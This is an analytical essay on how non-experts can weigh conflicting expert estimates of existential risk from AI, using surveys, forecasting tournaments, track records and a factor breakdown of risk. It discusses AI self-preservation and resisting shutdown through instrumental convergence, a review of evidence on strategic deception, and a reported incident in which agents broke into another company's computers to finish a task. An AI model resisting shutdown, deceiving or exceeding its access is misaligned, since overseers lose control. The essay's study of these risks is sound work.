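Field's best-known result concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, a machine built only to prove theorems could prove more with more computers and none if it were switched off, so it would have reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off even if nobody had given it those aims. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but the detailed results are a little less stark. In those, 21%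 knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

The least concerned participants in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those who did not know it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

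That is possible, but the causation could run the other way. A researcher who thinks the subject far-fetched has little reason to read about it, just as people who don't believe in homeopathy seldom know its vocabulary. People who know a field's vocabulary tend to believe in it, whether or not the field is sound. Occupation could also explain some of the pattern, since safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs and may have chosen those jobs because they were worried.

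The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of 0.23). People can also have the idea without knowing the term. Most participants barely knew the phrase, but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI. The more concerned participants, meanwhile, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the sceptics did.

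An experiment can separate the explanations better than a correlation can. Field randomly assigned each participant to read either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on opinions. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise is more telling. Its sceptics still put the risk at 0.12% after eight weeks of study and debate, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their low estimate.

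Field's result therefore gives some reason to discount a large group of mildly unconcerned researchers who have never looked into the question, but almost no reason to discount a sceptic who has. LeCun, for example, claims that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. That is close to a direct denial of instrumental convergence, so his scepticism is very unlikely to come from not knowing the idea.

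### What each side stands to gain

Goldman thinks a novice may favour one expert over another because of their interests if the novice has excellent evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the favoured expert, and nothing else to go on. In the dispute over AI, experts can gain from giving either high or low estimates of the risk.

LeCun runs an AI company, Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and Andreessen invests in technology. All three have a financial interest in reassuring the public, because alarm could bring rules that hurt them. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), critics accuse the alarmed companies of self-interest too, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals. Economists call it regulatory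 capture when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a company gains more from overstating AI risk or from understating it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages cover risk factors, against 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning among them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company selling shares has to disclose its risks and has reason to list even remote ones, so the warning may overstate Anthropic's concern.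 In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues instead that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company. A business about to sell shares may want its technology to look momentous and its future to look safe, and a reader who doesn't know which motive is stronger can't tell whether to adjust its risk estimates up or down.

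Even proven bias would not show that the claim is false. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence either way, and the right response is to ignore it. Many people who dismiss the warnings as marketing seem to mistakenly treat them as a sign of safety and conclude that the risk must be small. Some alarmed experts also have no AI product to sell. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton left Google in 2023 specifically so that he could speak freely about risk.

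Safety researchers also have a financial interest, because their salaries and grants depend on other people believing that AI is dangerous. Goldman warns that a research community can exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to win funding. Anthropic has far more money at stake, having raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's account, but safety researchers' salaries still matter to them, even if their field is small.

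The selection of worried people into safety work may distort opinion even more than money does. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers are alarmed, and that 30 of those 100 go into safety work, compared with 9 of the other 900. Then 30 of the 39 safety researchers (77%) are alarmed, compared with 10% of all the researchers, even though nobody has discovered anything about AI. Among the 961 who stay outside safety work, the alarmed share falls only to 7%. Selection can therefore greatly change the balance of opinion in a small field while hardly affecting the larger field around it.

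For this reason, a safety researcher's alarm is better evidence if it arose after they started studying AI. Hinton had spent his career building neural networks and thought general AI was decades away until shortly before his warning. Selection into safety work can't explain his change of mind. A safety researcher who became a sceptic would be equally informative.

### When speaking out has a price

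Goldman cites a medical study that shows why it matters whether a conclusion suits the person who reaches it. In 1999, Friedberg and colleagues compared published studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Suppose that the two groups studied similar drugs, that the nonprofits were always right, and that companies never reported a good drug as bad. Then 38 out of 100 drugs are bad, but companies report only 5 of them as bad. Of the other 95 drugs, 62 are good. A drug that a company study doesn't report as bad therefore has a 65% chance of being good, barely above the 62% we would have assumed without any study. Any drug that a company does report as bad is certainly bad. Real studies are less clear-cut, but a conclusion that harms the person or company announcing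 it is usually stronger evidence than one that helps them.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote on X that those developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, but his motives were not entirely simple, since he still held shares in OpenAI and his post drew more than 115 million views.

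The size of that audience is not evidence either way about whether he is right. Lichtenberg notes that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. A post can spread because the public is ready for it, or because the right accounts happen to share it early.

By Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses, Coxon is a good witness to what the people he worked among say in private, but on the risk itself he is one more researcher with an opinion. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. So he was not reporting hidden misconduct that would by itself change an outsider's estimate.

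Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to do so. The admission about the plan was plainly against his employer's interest, six or seven weeks before it published its prospectus. The estimate was easier to give, because it is in line with the range that Anthropic's chief executive gives in public and makes Hubinger's field look important. A reader should therefore give more extra credit to the admission than to the estimate.

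Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This may be because they see more, including unreleased models. But selection could produce the same pattern if the people who joined in the company's early years were already the most worried about AI.

The value of such a sacrifice depends on how suspicious the reader was beforehand. Suppose a reader would give the two invented experts equal weight if both were sincere, for an average of 10.05%, but would ignore the alarmed expert's 20% if it were only marketing, leaving the sceptic's 0.1%. If the reader thinks sincerity and marketing equally likely, their estimate is halfway between, at about 5.1%. The alarmed expert then gives up a fortune in order to speak. If a sincere person is ten times as likely to do this as an insincere one, the odds of sincerity rise from 1:1 to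 10:1, a probability of about 91%, and the reader's estimate rises to about 9.1%.

The sacrifice has nearly doubled the estimate, but no sacrifice could raise it above 10.05%. Giving up money shows that people mean what they say but has no bearing on how well they estimate risk, so a reader who never doubted the alarmed expert's sincerity should not change their estimate.

Some critics accept that the people giving these warnings are sincere but still reject their conclusion. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, suspects that the leaders of these companies and many of their employees have been shaped by an ideology of technological salvation, in which they see themselves as bringing about either paradise or destruction. He doubts that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. The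 fact that some people gave up shares doesn't answer his suspicion, because a true believer would give them up as readily as someone who saw the risk clearly. But Newport offers the ideology as a guess, and an outsider could as easily suspect other computer scientists of a professional habit of dismissing talk of superintelligence. Such charges are too easy to make about anyone to change much how we weigh the experts' estimates.

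### When the checks favour a sceptic

Expertise is a reason to prefer a sceptic who has studied both present AI systems and the safety literature, if the alarmed expert is known for something else, such as physics or politics. Incentives are a reason to prefer a sceptic who gains nothing by reassuring people, if the alarmed expert sells protection against the danger or raises money by warning of it. The case for a sceptic would be strongest if they lost something by stating their view. If a safety researcher whose grants depended on public concern announced that the risk was only 0.1%, and lost the grants as a result, that statement would deserve the same extra credit as Coxon's.

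LeCun and Hinton deserve nearly equal weight. They have matching credentials, and both speak beyond their field when they talk about human extinction. LeCun has a company and Hinton no longer works for one, which favours Hinton slightly. But LeCun's opinion has hardly changed since before he founded that company, although he worked for Meta then and so already had an employer with a stake in AI. There is even less reason to prefer either a chip company's chief executive who calls the danger unscientific or an AI company's chief executive who calls it serious, because both have billions of dollars that depend on what the public believes. A reader comparing people like these should start from roughly equal weights and change them only if something else, such as a forecasting record, separates the two.

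## Check the track records

Credentials and interests barely separate LeCun from Hinton, so a reader might also check their past forecasts. Of the kinds of evidence Goldman lists, a track record depends least on anyone's opinion, because an outsider can compare what a forecaster said with what happened. But nobody has a record of forecasting existential catastrophes. The nearest substitute comes from a 2022 tournament in which the same people forecast both the fate of humanity and events that would be settled within about three years.

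### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biological threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again before submitting new forecasts.

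It is hard to pay people for accuracy about an event that nobody would survive. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament* that the tournament's organisers rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants, correct forecasts of nearer events, and correct guesses about what other participants would say. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that people who think harder get closer to the truth, and therefore closer to one another.

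The median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. This roughly eightfold gap is much smaller than the 250-fold gap between the invented alarmed expert and sceptic. Opinions varied widely within each group. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

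Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

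Alexander quotes a simpler explanation from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI. McCluskey said the organisers had spread the discussion over dozens of questions, which left little time for the main disagreements about AI. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, and he found that many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype.

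The experts were not a fair sample of their professions either. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure therefore comes from experts who cared enough about the subject to finish, and it is probably affected by the same selection effects that make safety researchers look more alarmed than their field as a whole.

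Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every extinction risk, but this is poor evidence that sceptics are better at predicting what AI will do. Superforecasters had an advantage in predicting answers mainly because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

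By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
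| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, the superforecasters gave these four outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts gave them 24.6%. The experts did better on AI, but they too thought it quite unlikely that these outcomes would happen, and they did.

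The experts' lead disappeared over all 38 questions. Both experts and superforecasters had been too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

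The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The test had few questions and the forecasters differed little in skill, so it could have missed a modest link, but it does not support the claim that the best forecasters are sceptics or the claim that they are alarmed.

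### How much the AI results should count

A reader who cares only about AI might set the hydrogen aside and use the four AI results. If they were independent, the likelihood ratios could be multiplied:

(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65

Someone who began by trusting the two groups equally would end up placing 98.5% of their trust in the domain experts. If the invented alarmed expert got that 98.5% weight and the sceptic got the remaining 1.5%, the weighted average of their estimates would be 19.7%, and the sceptic's estimate would barely affect it.

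That is far too strong a conclusion from four questions. All four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved after 2022, so they were not independent. If the dependence were complete, any world with an olympiad gold would also have the three benchmark scores. Each group's probability for all four outcomes would then equal its probability for the gold alone, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The evidence would favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, which would give them 79% of the reader's trust. The right ratio is between 3.7 and 65, and probably much closer to 3.7.

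Even the ranking of the two groups may not be stable. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH would be 12.7% by June 2022. Many of them thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Grey and Segerie report that progress was much faster, that forecasters underestimated it again in a follow-up for 2023, and that experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did.

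A larger problem is that a forecaster can be wrong about when powerful AI will arrive but still right that it will be safe. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%, and the domain experts' median was 6%. So by their own estimates, superforecasters who had foreseen rapid progress would still have been much less worried than the experts. The four AI results are very weak evidence about which group is right on that remaining difference.

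The same difficulty limits what future results can settle. In Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, sceptical and worried groups debated for eight weeks in 2023 and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The groups expected the answer to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

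Superforecasters have also changed their minds about progress since 2022. By spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups may still be underestimating progress. In late 2025 the median expert on the institute's LEAP panel forecast that the best score on a test of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. So a superforecaster who gives a low risk estimate today is not relying on the slow progress that the 2022 group expected.

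This evidence gives domain experts a small advantage on questions about AI. The tournament results justify moving from equal weights to at most about two to one in the alarmed expert's favour, which gives an average of 13.4%. Even that assumes the sceptic resembles the superforecasters of 2022, and LeCun plainly doesn't, because he has spent his life building neural networks.

### Failed limits and failed alarms

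Individual experts rarely give enough scored forecasts to calculate anything. Readers more often come across a single embarrassing prediction, quoted by the other side.

Sceptics' wrong predictions tend to be about what AI could not do. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 language models were answering such questions correctly. The superforecasters made a milder error of the same kind when they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold by July 2025, since they had not ruled it out.

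When AI passes a limit that a sceptic predicted, this should count against the sceptic more if their estimate relied on that limit. Suppose one sceptic reaches 0.1% by giving very powerful AI a 1% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. If progress persuades this sceptic that arrival is 80% likely, they must raise their estimate to 8% to be consistent. Another sceptic reaches 0.1% by giving arrival an 80% chance and catastrophe after it a 0.125% chance. A machine that wins olympiad gold would not surprise the second sceptic or give them reason to worry more. Likewise, LeCun's mistake about the table does not undermine his argument that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

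Alarmed experts have also made wrong predictions. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later radiologists were still in demand. Hinton had overestimated AI where LeCun had underestimated it, but one example each is not enough to rank them.

The best-known criticism of an alarmed expert's track record is of Yudkowsky's, whose risk estimate is above 95%. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), a post on a discussion site for effective altruists, argued that Yudkowsky's forecasts about technology had been mixed at best and often overconfident. Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction, and that his own team could build AGI before 2010. He had also been confident that AI would advance in a sudden leap, in one place,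 without much computing power. Since then, several companies have made progress using enormous amounts of computing power. Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention, and objected only to giving his dramatic estimates extra weight.

This criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility because it came from inside a movement that takes AI risk seriously. But it was selective, as any list of someone's mistakes will be. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

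Yudkowsky's record also contains a success, which should be counted alongside the nanotechnology. When the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a bet about the mathematical olympiad in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of reaching gold by 2025. The tournament's domain experts gave that outcome 8.6% and its superforecasters 2.3%. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42, as Willison notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. On this one question, Yudkowsky beat the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 7.

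Sceptical predictions can also be proved wrong sooner than alarmed ones. A prediction that AI will never do something fails as soon as AI does it, but a prediction that AI will probably destroy us this century cannot fail before 2100. While AI is improving quickly, lists of failed predictions will therefore make sceptics look worse than they are. Alarms that set an early date are the exception, and a reader should count missed dates against the people who set them. If everyone is still alive at the end of the decade covered by Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, that will be only slight evidence against him, because he gave survival a chance of up to 90%.

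### Whether any record could be good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can validate an estimate of existential risk from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it: past cases, a tested theory, and the forecaster's own record.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these involved losing control of a machine more intelligent than its makers. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and know enough physical theory to work out how often a catastrophic one should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

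Narayanan and Kapoor object that a forecaster's skill on other questions may not carry over to AI risk. We would not believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if they had called many elections correctly. They add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. In their example, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a number below 1%, even for an event whose true probability is one in a million. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

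The figure of a hundred million questions applies only if the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, because their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%. If every question were about an event that rare, about 1,000 would be enough.

It would be far easier to expose a forecaster who says 20% when the truth is 0.1%. Suppose the forecaster gives 20% to each of twenty unrelated disasters and none of them happens. If 20% was right, the chance of that is 0.8 to the power 20, or 1.2%. If 0.1% was right, it is 98%. That is a likelihood ratio of 85 against the forecaster, so twenty such questions would be enough to test an alarmed expert's 20%. The obstacle is that nobody can name twenty events enough like an AI takeover for the result to carry over, and Narayanan and Kapoor are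 right about that.

Their argument about bias is less convincing than their argument about unreliability. They list reasons why estimates may be too high, such as the attraction of AI safety and forecasting for people who are already worried. They set aside possible underestimation because, they say, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for making policy, but it doesn't help us estimate the risk. They also say that if we trust anyone's numbers, we should trust the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because trained forecasters have outperformed specialists in the past. But in the tournament's 2025 scoring, the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the specialists did better on AI.

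People usually raise the complaint about missing evidence against high estimates. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, calls Hubinger's figure of more than 10% "wildly irresponsible" because it isn't based on any data, model or observation. This objection, like Huang's about missing science, applies equally to the sceptic's 0.1%, which is the more confident claim of the two. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rightly asked whether the uncertainty counts against both sides.

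Low estimates need support too. We all give a tiny probability to aliens landing next year without studying the matter, but that estimate is supported by all the years in which none landed. The years without an AI catastrophe are much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI is more capable than people, because no such AI existed in those years. Anyone who rejects the 20% estimate because nobody can validate it has to reject the 0.1% estimate for the same reason.

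## Compare the arguments behind the numbers

Nobody can validate an estimate of 0.1% or 20%, but a reader can compare the reasons experts give for such estimates. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky advise readers to assess both sides' arguments for themselves. Levy would answer that novices can't tell a sound technical argument from a bad one presented well, and it's true that they can't judge many of the premises. But a reader can often see, without judging every premise, whether an expert has answered the main objection to their view, keeps repeating a claim that others have rebutted, or says what would change their mind.

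### Layers of argument and reply

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes debates like this one as having layers. The bottom layer consists of the arguments that occur to people when they first think about an issue. The next contains the usual replies, followed by the replies to those, and so on. Gowers finds it disheartening when someone who denies climate change repeats a bottom-layer argument whose answer has been easy to find for years, but he admits that until recently his own objections to AI risk were of the same kind. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never published, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and he doubted that it had any.

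The usual reply to the claim that machines have no desires is that behaviour matters more than desire. A chess program presumably wants nothing, yet it defends its king because that wins games. A system good enough at pursuing an assigned goal might likewise resist being switched off. Someone who says only that machines have no desires hasn't answered this argument. Sceptics can respond, as a commenter on AI Impacts' list of arguments did, that today's models learn from human writing and work as assistants, so they understand human motives far better than a chess program does. Alarmed experts can reply that understanding what people want doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since confidence tricksters understand it too.

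In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry still answers "nothing much" after several exchanges with critics. He and Simon Friederich published a fairly reassuring argument about how AI evolves. Three biologists and AI scholars criticised it in a paper warning about "evolvable AI", and Boudry replied in an essay and then in a commentary submitted to the same journal. Even a reader who can't judge the biology can see that he has responded to informed critics.

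Alarmed experts also make bottom-layer arguments. One is that humans dominate other animals because we are cleverer, so cleverer machines will dominate us. AI Impacts lists several objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them, human power may come more from shared culture than from individual brains, and powerful countries do not usually wipe out weaker ones. An alarmed expert who repeats the comparison without addressing any of these objections deserves no more credit than the sceptic who says machines lack desires.

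There is also a partial answer to the suspicion that the warnings are hype. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president about the existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how worrying the speed of development is, without relying on AI companies. Terence Tao, who published Green's post, supported the letter but was not eligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry. The signatories are well placed to judge what AI can do in mathematics, but not whether it will stay under control.

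Some remarks don't belong to any layer because they don't address a premise, and AI could be dangerous even if they were all true. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei is "deluded" and that many people in AI safety have an agenda. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people at AI companies are naive 25-year-olds who do no engineering.

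People can have an answer to everything and still be wrong, as conspiracy theorists are. The layers are more useful for discounting people who have not engaged with the debate than for ranking those who have. Gowers has now read a good deal on both sides and is still too uncertain to recommend a position.

### Splitting the two estimates into factors

It helps to know which premise affects the numbers most, and working this out takes no technical training. *Will AI end everything?* is the text of a talk on building an estimate from its parts. The speaker reports that listeners most often said it helped them think about the question for themselves instead of deferring.

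For the invented sceptic and alarmed expert, three factors are enough:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI) × P(misaligned, given capable AI) × P(containment fails, given capable and misaligned AI)

"Capable" here means better than people at nearly all mental work by 2100, and "misaligned" means pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Containment fails if people cannot correct or stop such a system before it does permanent harm. The last column of the table shows what the sceptic's 0.1% would become if the sceptic accepted only the alarmed expert's figure in that row.

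| Factor | Sceptic | Alarmed expert | Sceptic's total after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers build capable AI | 50% | 90% | 0.18% |
| It is misaligned | 2% | 45% | 2.25% |
| Containment fails | 10% | 50% | 0.5% |
| All three multiplied | 0.1% | about 20% | |

The disagreement about misalignment affects this pair's estimates most. If the sceptic accepted the alarmed expert's figure for misalignment, the sceptic's overall estimate would be 22.5 times higher, whereas accepting the figure for capable AI would less than double it. If the alarmed expert accepted the sceptic's 2% for misalignment, their overall estimate would fall from 20% to 0.9%. A reader with limited time should therefore focus on the arguments about misalignment, although newspapers write far more about how soon AI will overtake us.

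The second and third factors are conditional, which is easy to forget. Suppose AI developers are equally likely to turn out careful or reckless. Careful developers never build a misaligned system and would contain one if they did. Reckless developers have a 4% chance of building one and a 20% chance of failing to contain it. The averages are 2% for misalignment and 10% for failed containment, which are the sceptic's figures, and their product is 0.2%. But only reckless developers build misaligned systems, so the right figure for failed containment is 20%, and the true product is 0.4%. Someone who estimated each factor separately would underestimate the risk by half.

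Long chains can understate a risk even more. If a catastrophe requires ten steps and someone gives each a 50% chance, the total is about 0.1%. At 85% each, it is about 20%. A difference of 35 percentage points per step can account for the whole disagreement between the two invented experts. Most people hesitate to call any step of a strange story 85% likely, even when the earlier steps would make it that likely.

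Safety can also be described as a chain. If ten developers each build a very powerful system, and each has an independent 98% chance of doing it safely, the chance that all ten succeed is about 82%. So when a sceptic puts the chance of misalignment at 2%, it matters whether they mean the chance for a typical system or the chance that at least one of all the systems built is misaligned.

The three factors also cover only one route to catastrophe. AI Impacts' list includes people using AI to develop new weapons, and people gradually handing over decisions until they no longer control the future. Neither requires a misaligned AI, so someone who finds those routes plausible has to raise the total estimate.

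### LeCun's premises and the replies to them

LeCun has argued about all three factors. On capability, he told TIME in 2023 that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines. He still held this view at the 2026 VivaTech conference, where, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said there is no path to human-level intelligence through LLMs, though he accepted that they are superhuman at translation and some coding. In Seoul that October, he said that outside mathematics and software, AI still only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that AI does not understand the physical world well enough and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system.

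Mathematics and software are large exceptions. Gowers writes that Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research in 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, partly because he saw little future for the kind he enjoyed. People also use mathematics and software to build AI, so progress in them could speed up progress elsewhere. But the ability to prove theorems doesn't show that a machine can run a factory or a power station, and some of the sceptical forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 thought physical abilities would be essential for doing great harm.

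Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, this argument does little to support an estimate as low as 0.1%. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session in which he called LLMs a dead end only as a way to reach superintelligence, and proposed another design that makes predictions about an abstract model of the world and leaves out unpredictable detail. His company is trying to build AI that overtakes LLMs. So he doubts LLMs more than he doubts that superintelligence can be built. For the invented sceptic, even raising the chance of capable AI from 50% to 90% increases the risk only to 0.18%.

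His argument about misalignment is more important. He told TIME that the desire to dominate is found in social species with hierarchies, and that humans evolved it. Orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and they have no such desire. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, classifies premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Under that scheme, the claim about orangutans is factual, and most alarmed experts could accept it. They reject the causal premise that a machine without the instinct to dominate won't seek power.

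They reject it because of instrumental convergence, which would give a capable machine reason to seek power whatever its goal. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* illustrates this with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be cubes. Their goals don't obviously conflict, since everything could be a red cube, but if each person cares about nothing else, each has reason to control all the material there is. The example works for a "utility maximiser", which always does whatever best serves a fixed goal. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and alarmed experts is about whether trained AI systems resemble one.

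Experiments have only begun to answer this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies that looked for eight properties that could lead to loss of control. It rated the evidence for six of these, including strategic deception and self-preservation, as "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and where they are running. The two available studies of whether models can copy themselves without help had conflicting results. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the laboratory.

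This gives a sceptic some support. Three of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, and they acknowledge that they probably included too many striking results, yet they found nothing stronger than weak evidence. But the newest models they covered date from mid-2025, and they point out that researchers may never be able to responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. A sceptic who will accept only real-world proof might therefore not get it until an accident happens.

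The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also gives some support to both sides. LeCun says OpenAI's agents only followed instructions. If so, they had no wish to rebel, as he would expect. But instrumental convergence doesn't require such a wish, and a system that breaks into another company's computers to finish an assigned task is a small example of what alarmed experts predict. Bengio's estimate also included people turning AI against humanity, and some people certainly wish to dominate.

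LeCun's argument about containment relies on engineering. He told TIME that nobody would put a thousand passengers on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and that nobody will build superintelligence that way either. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's safe aircraft killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could learn from those crashes because each one killed only a tiny fraction of humanity. LeCun's answer in Seoul was that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear. If he is right, developers will see small failures first and can fix them, and the incidents of 2026 may be examples of such failures.

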